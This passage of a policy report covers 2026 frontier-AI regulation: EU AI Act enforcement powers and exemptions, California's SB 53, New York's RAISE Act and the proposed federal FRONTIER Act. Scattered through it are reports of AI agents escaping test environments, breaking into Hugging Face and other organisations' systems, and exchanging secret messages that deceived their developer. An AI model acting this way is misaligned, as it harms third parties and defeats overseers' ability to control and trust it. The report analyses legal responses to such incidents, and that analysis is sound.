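Some of the Code's commitments are relevant to AGI. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) quotes a commitment to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of such risks. Signatories must also report how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how they plan to develop it over the next six months. These commitments could slow AI self-improvement, but each developer sets its own standard for acceptable risk. The rules on incidents are firmer, and give signatories five days to submit an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

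The first 26 signatories of the Commission's AI code included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic signed too, while Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information.

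### The Commission's powers in order of use

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials ask a developer about its practices and press for improvements. The European Commission calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice". If they fail, the Office can move through a series of formal powers.

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
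| Information request | 91 | Demand documents and other information needed to check compliance |
| Evaluation | 92 | Obtain access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it |
| Measures | 93 | Require compliance or risk reduction, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU |
| Fine | 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

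The Commission can evaluate a model when a developer's answers are insufficient or when the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. Before August, it depended on developers' goodwill for access. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but after four or five meetings with Anthropic it still had no access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Claude Mythos Preview.

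Before requiring measures, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where many cases end this way. A developer might accept demanding safety conditions to avoid a formal finding against it.

The 3% limit on fines exceeds €15 million for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For Google's parent, Alphabet, the maximum would be more than €9 billion. The limit of 3% or €15 million also applies to ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model, because Article 101 sets one ceiling for these failures and for breaches of the main duties. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives this limit, but Christoph gives 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. In each case the Commission must show that the developer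 acted intentionally or negligently.

Withdrawal could cost a developer more than the largest fine. A company that made 20% of its sales in Europe would lose up to that share of its turnover if its products were unavailable there for a year. The Commission would need strong technical evidence to defend a withdrawal order in court, and it has few people to gather it. Christoph describes the present unit for systemic risk as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

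### From the August requests to the planned investigations

The Commission used Article 91 for the first time within a month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's date of 29 August for the first requests is therefore too late.

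One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the requests the first enforcement actions under the Act but would not name the recipients, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients included Chinese companies and that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October.

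By then, security incidents had given the Commission a more specific reason to write to OpenAI and Anthropic. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's Claude models had entered other organisations' systems in three cases during security tests. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs. A configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, and they got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points. Both companies told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

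The Commission did not think these voluntary accounts were enough, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays a Euronews report. In October, after consulting the scientific panel, the AI Office asked both companies about their security, their use of outside evaluators and their monitoring of models. It also asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. The Commission had only requested information, though Punto Informatico described this as an investigation.

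A formal investigation would be the next step. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Nobody has yet found that either company broke the Act.

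### Whether the research exemption covers an escaped model

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before the system or model goes on the market or into service. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the activity must still comply with other EU law, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

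The developers have a straightforward argument that the Act doesn't apply, because they were testing models and the Act doesn't cover testing before release. Article 3(63) supports this argument, since its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research before putting them on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, interprets both the testing exemption and the definition this way. If an unreleased model isn't legally a general-purpose model, Article 55 imposes no duties on its developer. A model's escape may break computer-crime law, but it doesn't put the model on the market.

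The Commission disagrees about what happens after the escape. An official quoted by Punto Informatico accepted that research is exempt from the rules during testing, but said the rules begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The sentence about real-world testing gives the Commission some support, because the agents were acting on real computers. But Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI had not planned a trial on Hugging Face's servers. The official's reading also relies on an effect on the EU market, whereas Article 2(8) refers to putting a model on that market. A court could adopt the Commission's interpretation because it fits the Act's aim of protecting the public, but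 the wording favours the developers.

The Commission may have a better argument about GPT-5.6, one of the models involved. It had a limited launch on 26 June, before the attack began during a test on 9 July. If any of the launch partners was in Europe, or if the broader launch had reached Europe by 9 July, GPT-5.6 was already on the market. In that case, the exemption would no longer cover tests of it, and OpenAI would have had to manage its risks throughout.

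The status of the more capable, unreleased model may depend on how OpenAI built it. The guidelines treat everything a developer makes from one large pretraining run as the same model, before and after release. If the unreleased model came from the same run as a product already on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that it was also on the market. If it came from a new run, the case for exempting it is much stronger. OpenAI's training records would show which run it came from, and the Commission can ask for them.

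Even if the Act applied, a fine for the July attack might be hard to defend. The duties had been in force for new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August, three weeks after the attack. OpenAI could object that the penalty did not exist at the time. The Commission could avoid much of this problem by focusing on how the company assessed and reduced the same risks after that date.

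It could also examine the precautions taken before the escape. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 2(8) would still be an obstacle to that argument for a model not yet on the market. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a final interpretation.

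### What the Act covers inside a company

A developer can use a model for a long time before selling it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before its public release. California's SB 53 explicitly covers the risks of internal use, but the AI Act does not mention internal deployment. The Act's scope depends partly on the difference between a model and a system.

An AI system is a model together with the software and tools that let it do things. Article 2(1) covers a provider that puts a system into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, the same article refers only to placing them on the market. A developer can therefore argue that the article does not cover a model it uses only internally, because it has not offered the model to anyone.

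Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks this argument usually fails. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model that writes code or runs experiments needs tools and access to computers, so in practice it is nearly always part of a system. Under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover weak, specialised systems in a company's offices but not the company's most powerful ones.

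But the same recital exempts a model used for purely internal processes if these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines likewise count internal use as placing a model on the market only when the use is essential in that sense or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that answers customers' complaints would probably count as essential. It is less clear whether a model that helps design its successor is essential to a product that doesn't exist yet.

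Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Since AI research is a science, a company might claim this exemption for a system that automates it. Recital 25 makes that difficult by distinguishing scientific research from research aimed at products.

The Act defines neither scientific research nor product research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law. That law defines scientific research as experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes pilot plants and improvements to production. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific research, but finding ways to use chips more efficiently to train the next commercial model would not. Pistillo concedes that size is an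 imperfect guide, because the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and scientific. Purpose is also hard to determine when one discovery can improve both a theory and a product. Still, a model that staff also use for legal work or customer support can hardly have research as its sole purpose.

Location may matter more than any of this. If the model, its users and its output all stay in California, the developer has probably not used it in the Union. Pistillo points out that giving staff in a European office access to the system, or letting them use its results, could be enough to bring the system under the Act. A developer could avoid this by keeping its European staff away from the system and its results.

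The legal position changes if the developer later sells the model in Europe. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pretraining run. According to Arab48, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters that the rules cover the whole lifecycle. This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that the rules do not apply during testing. A workable compromise would be for the developer to account for the risks of development when it releases the model, but it might then never have to do so for a model it doesn't release.

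### Release delays in Europe

Europeans have often waited longer than Americans for AI products, but the best-known delays have other legal causes.

| Product | What happened in Europe | Law behind the delay |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 | Data protection |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, four months after its first launch | Data protection |
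| Meta AI assistant | Paused in June 2024 and launched in March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | Digital Markets Act |

All these delays ended before the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Companies may have been thinking about the coming rules, but they had more immediate problems. Irish regulators had questioned Google about privacy and had asked Meta not to train on Europeans' posts. Apple objected to the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology companies to open their products to competitors. In July 2024 Meta also withheld from the EU its models that handle images, citing an "unpredictable" regulatory environment, and told reporters that the problem was data-protection law.

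In 2026, most Europeans lacked access to two AI models for reasons unrelated to EU law. They lost Claude Fable 5 in June because of the American export order, and few could use Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic had restricted it to selected technology and security companies.

The AI Act does not require developers to wait for permission. They can keep training a model after notification and release it while its status is in dispute. The main direct burden is the cost of testing and documentation, though leading developers already test their models before launch. The Act could cause a delay if a developer found a risk it could not reduce, or if the Commission ordered a restriction. No such order had been reported by early December.

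In July 2025 more than 45 companies, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, signed a letter that called the rules for powerful models a threat to innovation and asked for a two-year delay, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). They were predicting the effects of rules they would have to pay to comply with, and some of their complaints concerned a Code that was not yet final. The Commission kept to its timetable for general-purpose models, but the EU later postponed most of the duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028, as the law firm WSGR explains.

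The Act probably has even less effect on the pace of frontier research than on European launches. No frontier developer has its headquarters in the EU, so the Commission's main leverage is access to the European market. A developer that lost that access could keep training models in the United States, but with less revenue to pay for them. A developer can also clearly exclude Europe in its terms of distribution, in which case the guidelines treat the company that brings the model into Europe as the responsible provider.

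### Changes in developers' safety practice

The clearest changes since August 2025 are in the information regulators receive. Developers now notify the Commission of their largest models, and most of the relevant developers have signed the Code and send the AI Office information about their risk management. They would have little reason to file these documents in Brussels without the Act. Both companies' early briefings on the summer's incidents are also consistent with the duty to report, although the companies were about to publish accounts anyway.

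It is much harder to show that the Act has made models safer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities by May 2024, before the Act came into force. Many of the Code's measures came from existing practice. California's SB 53 also applied throughout 2026, so an improvement that year may be due as much to that law as to the Act.

Meta refused to sign the Code, so it can be roughly compared with companies that did. Borak reports that models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were all involved in hacking incidents in 2026, so signing the Code did not prevent serious failures at two of its best-known signatories. But the Act binds Meta too, and the incidents differed, so comparing the three companies provides little evidence of what the Code achieved. All of the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic that prompted the October requests also happened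 before the Commission could fine anyone.

European requirements may influence models sold elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that signatories will follow the Code worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market would cost too much. This argument is more convincing for safeguards than for paperwork, because a developer that makes its model refuse to help European users with bioweapons has little reason to remove that safeguard in Brazil.

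The effect could grow if the Commission uses its powers soon. Christoph recalls that it opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of gaining new powers over large online platforms in August 2023, and that other platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. But the Commission did not fine X until December 2025, two years after opening the case. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, which may make the Commission more cautious this time. If an AI case also took two years, and time horizons continued to double every 3.6 months, models would by then complete tasks about a hundred times longer than when the case began.

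## State disclosure laws in the United States and the federal bill to replace them

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Its main statutes on frontier models are California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, and similar laws in New York and Illinois. All three require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace much of this state law with national rules. SB 53 and the federal bill apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which excludes many capable models.

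### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each frontier model and report serious incidents, but the state can't fine them under SB 53 if they don't. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 but had not released a product, so it would probably fall below the revenue threshold.

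The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. The law requires the developer to follow its own framework but does not set a level of acceptable risk. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments.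 It may redact trade secrets and security details.

SB 53 deals with internal deployment much more directly than the AI Act does. The developer's framework must cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, and the risk that such a model will get around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests. SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a company from using a model internally, even if it learns that the model is dangerous.

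Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get round its developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

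Employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks can report dangers to the attorney general or federal authorities, and the developer may not punish them or bind them to silence. If such an employee proves that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. This part of the law covers dangers from any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, including models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Employees in other roles, such as an engineer who notices a problem, may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

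### Enforcement and the Hugging Face break-in

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but by early December 2026 no case seeking a penalty under the law had become public. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, described broader monitoring of the industry's compliance with California law. But Bonta's November suit against OpenAI relied on older laws, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides for fines but not for what Bonta most wants, which is court orders to change how a company tests its models.

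A company's own promises can be hard to enforce, as an earlier dispute showed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. Breaches of precise commitments are easier to catch, so the law gives companies some reason to write vague ones.

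Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. McCandlish of Anthropic blames the compute threshold, although IT之家 reports that he also said Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures. Even if the model had met the threshold, the attack might not have fit the law's definition of an incident. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The state's best argument would be that the agents deceived OpenAI, since they exchanged secret messages during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. The state would then have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

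A month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### The bill that California's governor vetoed

SB 53 replaced a much stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. That bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 and would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

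The bill also required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. For a violation that caused harm or threatened public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. If that computing power cost $200 million, the penalty would be $20 million, 20 times the most SB 53 allows for one violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, and that smaller specialised models might be equally dangerous. He then appointed a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended the "trust but verify" approach that became SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes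 some of the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

SB 1047 would probably have handled the Hugging Face incident better, because its definition of a reportable incident included a model acting autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. But it used the same compute threshold as SB 53, so if McCandlish is right about the size of the models, SB 1047 would not have covered them either.

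### New York, Illinois and California's 2026 law

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53. The final law still differs from SB 53 in some details. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027.

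Illinois's Senate Bill 315, passed in 2026, is the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). SB 53 only requires a developer to explain how it uses outside assessors.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills in September 2026. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a commentary from AI Central, calls the result the first state framework for independent AI auditing and reports that OpenAI had dropped its opposition a day earlier. Illinois already required audits, so this description makes sense only if California was the first to set rules for auditors.

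On 4 September the legislators behind the three original laws (Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois) asked the leading laboratories to negotiate a joint limit on how fast they develop AI, with outside verification. They thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

### Which models the compute thresholds catch

IT之家 reports that Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made the same disclosure as McCandlish about most of the year's Claude models and added that many took far less than 10^26 FLOP. How this affects legal coverage depends on what each law counts.

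SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same formula. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's figures also include the later stages, so Anthropic can't have got below the threshold just by leaving out reinforcement learning.

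The formula still leaves gaps. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so SB 53 applies. If the developer instead splits the same 3 × 10^25 operations of further training equally between a coding model and a chat model made from the same pretrained base, each model has a total of 9.5 × 10^25, and SB 53 applies to neither.

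Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, creates a bigger gap. A developer could train a large model with 4 × 10^26 operations, keep it for internal use, and sell a small copy trained with 2 × 10^25. SB 53 would cover the large model and its internal use, but apparently not the copy. The EU counts more computing power, because Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the power used to generate synthetic training data.

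For models whose makers publish enough detail, anyone can estimate the total. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. Meta trained the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations of training compute. For closed models, outsiders have to guess the compute from hardware, prices and speed. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* charts such estimates by Epoch AI.

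| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10^26, by outside estimate | Yes | Yes |
| Most 2026 Claude models | Below 10^26 | Undisclosed | No |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Undisclosed | Almost certainly | Probably |

The last row is based on guesswork. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models are probably the exceptions to Kaplan's statement. He previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks several of them took less than 10^26. If a well-informed outsider can be wrong by a factor of three or more, a regulator can't safely rely on outside estimates to check whether a company has passed the threshold.

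Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer under SB 53, because one model above the threshold is enough. But most of the law's duties apply only to models that are above the threshold themselves. Anthropic could release a capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without publishing a risk summary, and the law would encourage but not require it to report an incident involving that model. In practice, the company publishes long reports on its smaller models.

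A threshold of 10^25 would cover more of the 2026 Claude models, though nobody outside Anthropic knows how many. It would also cover Llama 3.1 and other models that were impressive in 2024 but are now well behind the frontier. DeepSeek-V3 would fall below both thresholds, though US government testers found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Developers that sell in Europe already have to estimate whether their models have crossed 10^25, so the lower threshold would add little work for them.

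California can correct its law fairly easily. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify them. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the federal threshold but not lower it. If developers keep needing less compute for the same ability, their models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

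### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating developers by how much they spend on AI research and development. A company that spent, say, a billion dollars a year would have duties covering its whole operation, regardless of how much compute it used to train each model. Many of the dangers come from how a company works, including how it guards its weights, what it lets its agents do internally and how it runs its tests. The Hugging Face agents escaped because a test was poorly sealed, and a safer test environment would have been worth having whether training the models took 10^25 operations or 10^27.

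Anthropic's figures strengthen the case for this proposal. The company spends billions of dollars on research, and much of its progress comes from better methods that the size of a single training run doesn't measure. Spending is also easier to audit than compute, because accountants already examine it.

Like a revenue test, a spending test would miss a small group that built a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by copying a better-funded rival's methods. It might also cover a large retailer that spends heavily on product recommendations but builds nothing close to AGI. Companies could also avoid the test by dividing their research among subsidiaries or reclassifying their costs. Lawmakers can prevent much of this by counting affiliates together, as SB 53 does for revenue. They could cover the small group by imposing duties on any developer that either spends enough or trains a large enough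 model.

No American law or leading bill does this. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both a compute test and a company-size test. A company that spent $20 billion on AI but kept every model just below 10^26 operations would have no duties under either one.

### The federal campaign against state laws

When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. President Trump wanted to stop other states from following it. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order with much the same aim as the freeze, but without Congress. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge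 state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones, and agencies to consider withholding some federal money from states that kept them. It also called for draft legislation to preempt state laws, meaning that federal law would override them.

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The task force would need to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. It could argue that California is regulating business in other states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, most of which live outside the state. A free-speech challenge may be more promising. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report on how they moderate controversial content. SB 53 also compels companies to publish opinions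 about risk, though a court might see these as ordinary facts about a product's safety. The law was still in force in November 2026, when Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues published *Trust but Verify*, their guide to implementing it.

Only Congress can settle the matter nationally. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive federal framework proposed in Congress. The draft combined audits and disclosure for frontier developers with provisions on workers, cybersecurity and research. It would have blocked state rules on AI development for three years but let states continue to regulate how people use AI.

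The draft never became a formal bill. In July its sponsors introduced its core separately as the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the act's preemption is narrower in subject than the draft's but has no three-year limit. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, suggests that the sponsors had included the draft's other provisions to win votes.

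### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. It measures money over the previous 36 months, so a single good or bad year matters less than it does under California law.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each model and report incidents within 72 hours |
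| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Follow a published framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The licensed organisations would have the harder task of judging whether the framework is good enough. The bill defines acceptable risk as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Applying that definition means comparing, for example, faster drug discovery with a small chance of a pandemic, and no standard method exists for doing this. The organisations would see unredacted records and report to the government at least every six months. If they found an imminent catastrophic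 risk, they would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce.

The federal bill's definition of an incident includes loss of control even if nobody is hurt, which also corrects the weakness that the Hugging Face attack exposed in California's definition. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues.

Under the bill, a large developer would have to file a statement of its identity and owners before developing or operating a frontier model, but officials would not have to approve the model or judge its safety before release. Their strongest power would be the emergency order, which would let the Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew the final order on new findings. The developer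 could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

This procedure would provide much of what Anthropic lacked in June, including written reasons, conditions for lifting the order and a right to challenge it. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to use export controls by citing a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

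An emergency order could slow research far more than the June letter did, because it could stop training and internal use. If a 90-day final order followed a 45-day provisional one, the model would be idle for 135 days. At the current rate, time horizons would more than double in that period. Rivals could keep working, so one order would delay its target much more than the whole field.

The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing and incident reporting. Its sponsors aim to displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. But the bill preserves laws of general application, so California's nuisance and consumer-protection suit against OpenAI could continue. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers might survive too, because it falls outside those three areas. State attorneys general could enforce the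 federal rules if they opted in, although a federal case over the same violation would take priority.

The federal bill would give developers a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks and arrange audits. If it preempted state laws immediately, the largest developers might have fewer duties during that year than they have now.

The House referred the bill to its energy and science committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no vote. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

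### Plans from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for a federal framework includes evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports comparable across companies, outside audits, and a rule that ties government purchases to compliance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these parts depend on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. Congress could require audits now, but auditors need an agreed test to reach consistent verdicts on a model. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, since it gives officials only 180 days to write rules for verifiers.

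Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body, and has long favoured international institutions modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A standards body could develop the tests that OpenAI's blueprint assumes will exist, before the law relies on them. But nobody has to follow a standard until a statute, contract or customer requires it, so the two proposals would work better together. Either would also give the leading companies influence over the rules, because they employ many of the people who know how to write the tests.

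### Whether differing state laws slow development

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to prevent a "patchwork" of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. As an example of how definitions can diverge, the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites a Michigan bill that leaves out compute and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. If ten states each chose a different definition, a developer would need to check all ten before every release.

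So far, the enacted laws have become more alike. New York rewrote its act to follow California's SB 53, and a company that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. SB 53 overrides new city and county rules on the same subject and lets the state accept an equivalent federal incident report in place of its own. Disclosure duties rarely conflict, because a company can usually satisfy the strictest law and send copies to the other states. Conflicts would be more likely if one state required a change to a model that another state prohibited.

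Nobody appears to have published measured compliance costs for SB 53. As a rough illustration, suppose compliance takes 40 people at $400,000 each per year. That would cost $16 million a year, or 3.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.08% for one with $20 billion. Even if other states' paperwork doubled that cost, it would hardly affect a leading laboratory's research budget. It could matter for a new competitor, which is why AI Central's commentary treats audits and similar duties as barriers to entry.

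The state laws also don't require developers to wait before releasing a model. A developer can publish its SB 53 report at the moment of release, and no official has to read it first. If SB 53 slowed development in its first year, the effect was too small to stand out in METR's measurements of time horizons.

### Whether disclosure makes AI safer

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The major developers were already voluntarily writing the kind of framework that SB 53 requires, as the legislature noted in the law. Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 shortly before it took effect. The main change is that a large developer can now be fined for ignoring its framework or misleading the public about it.

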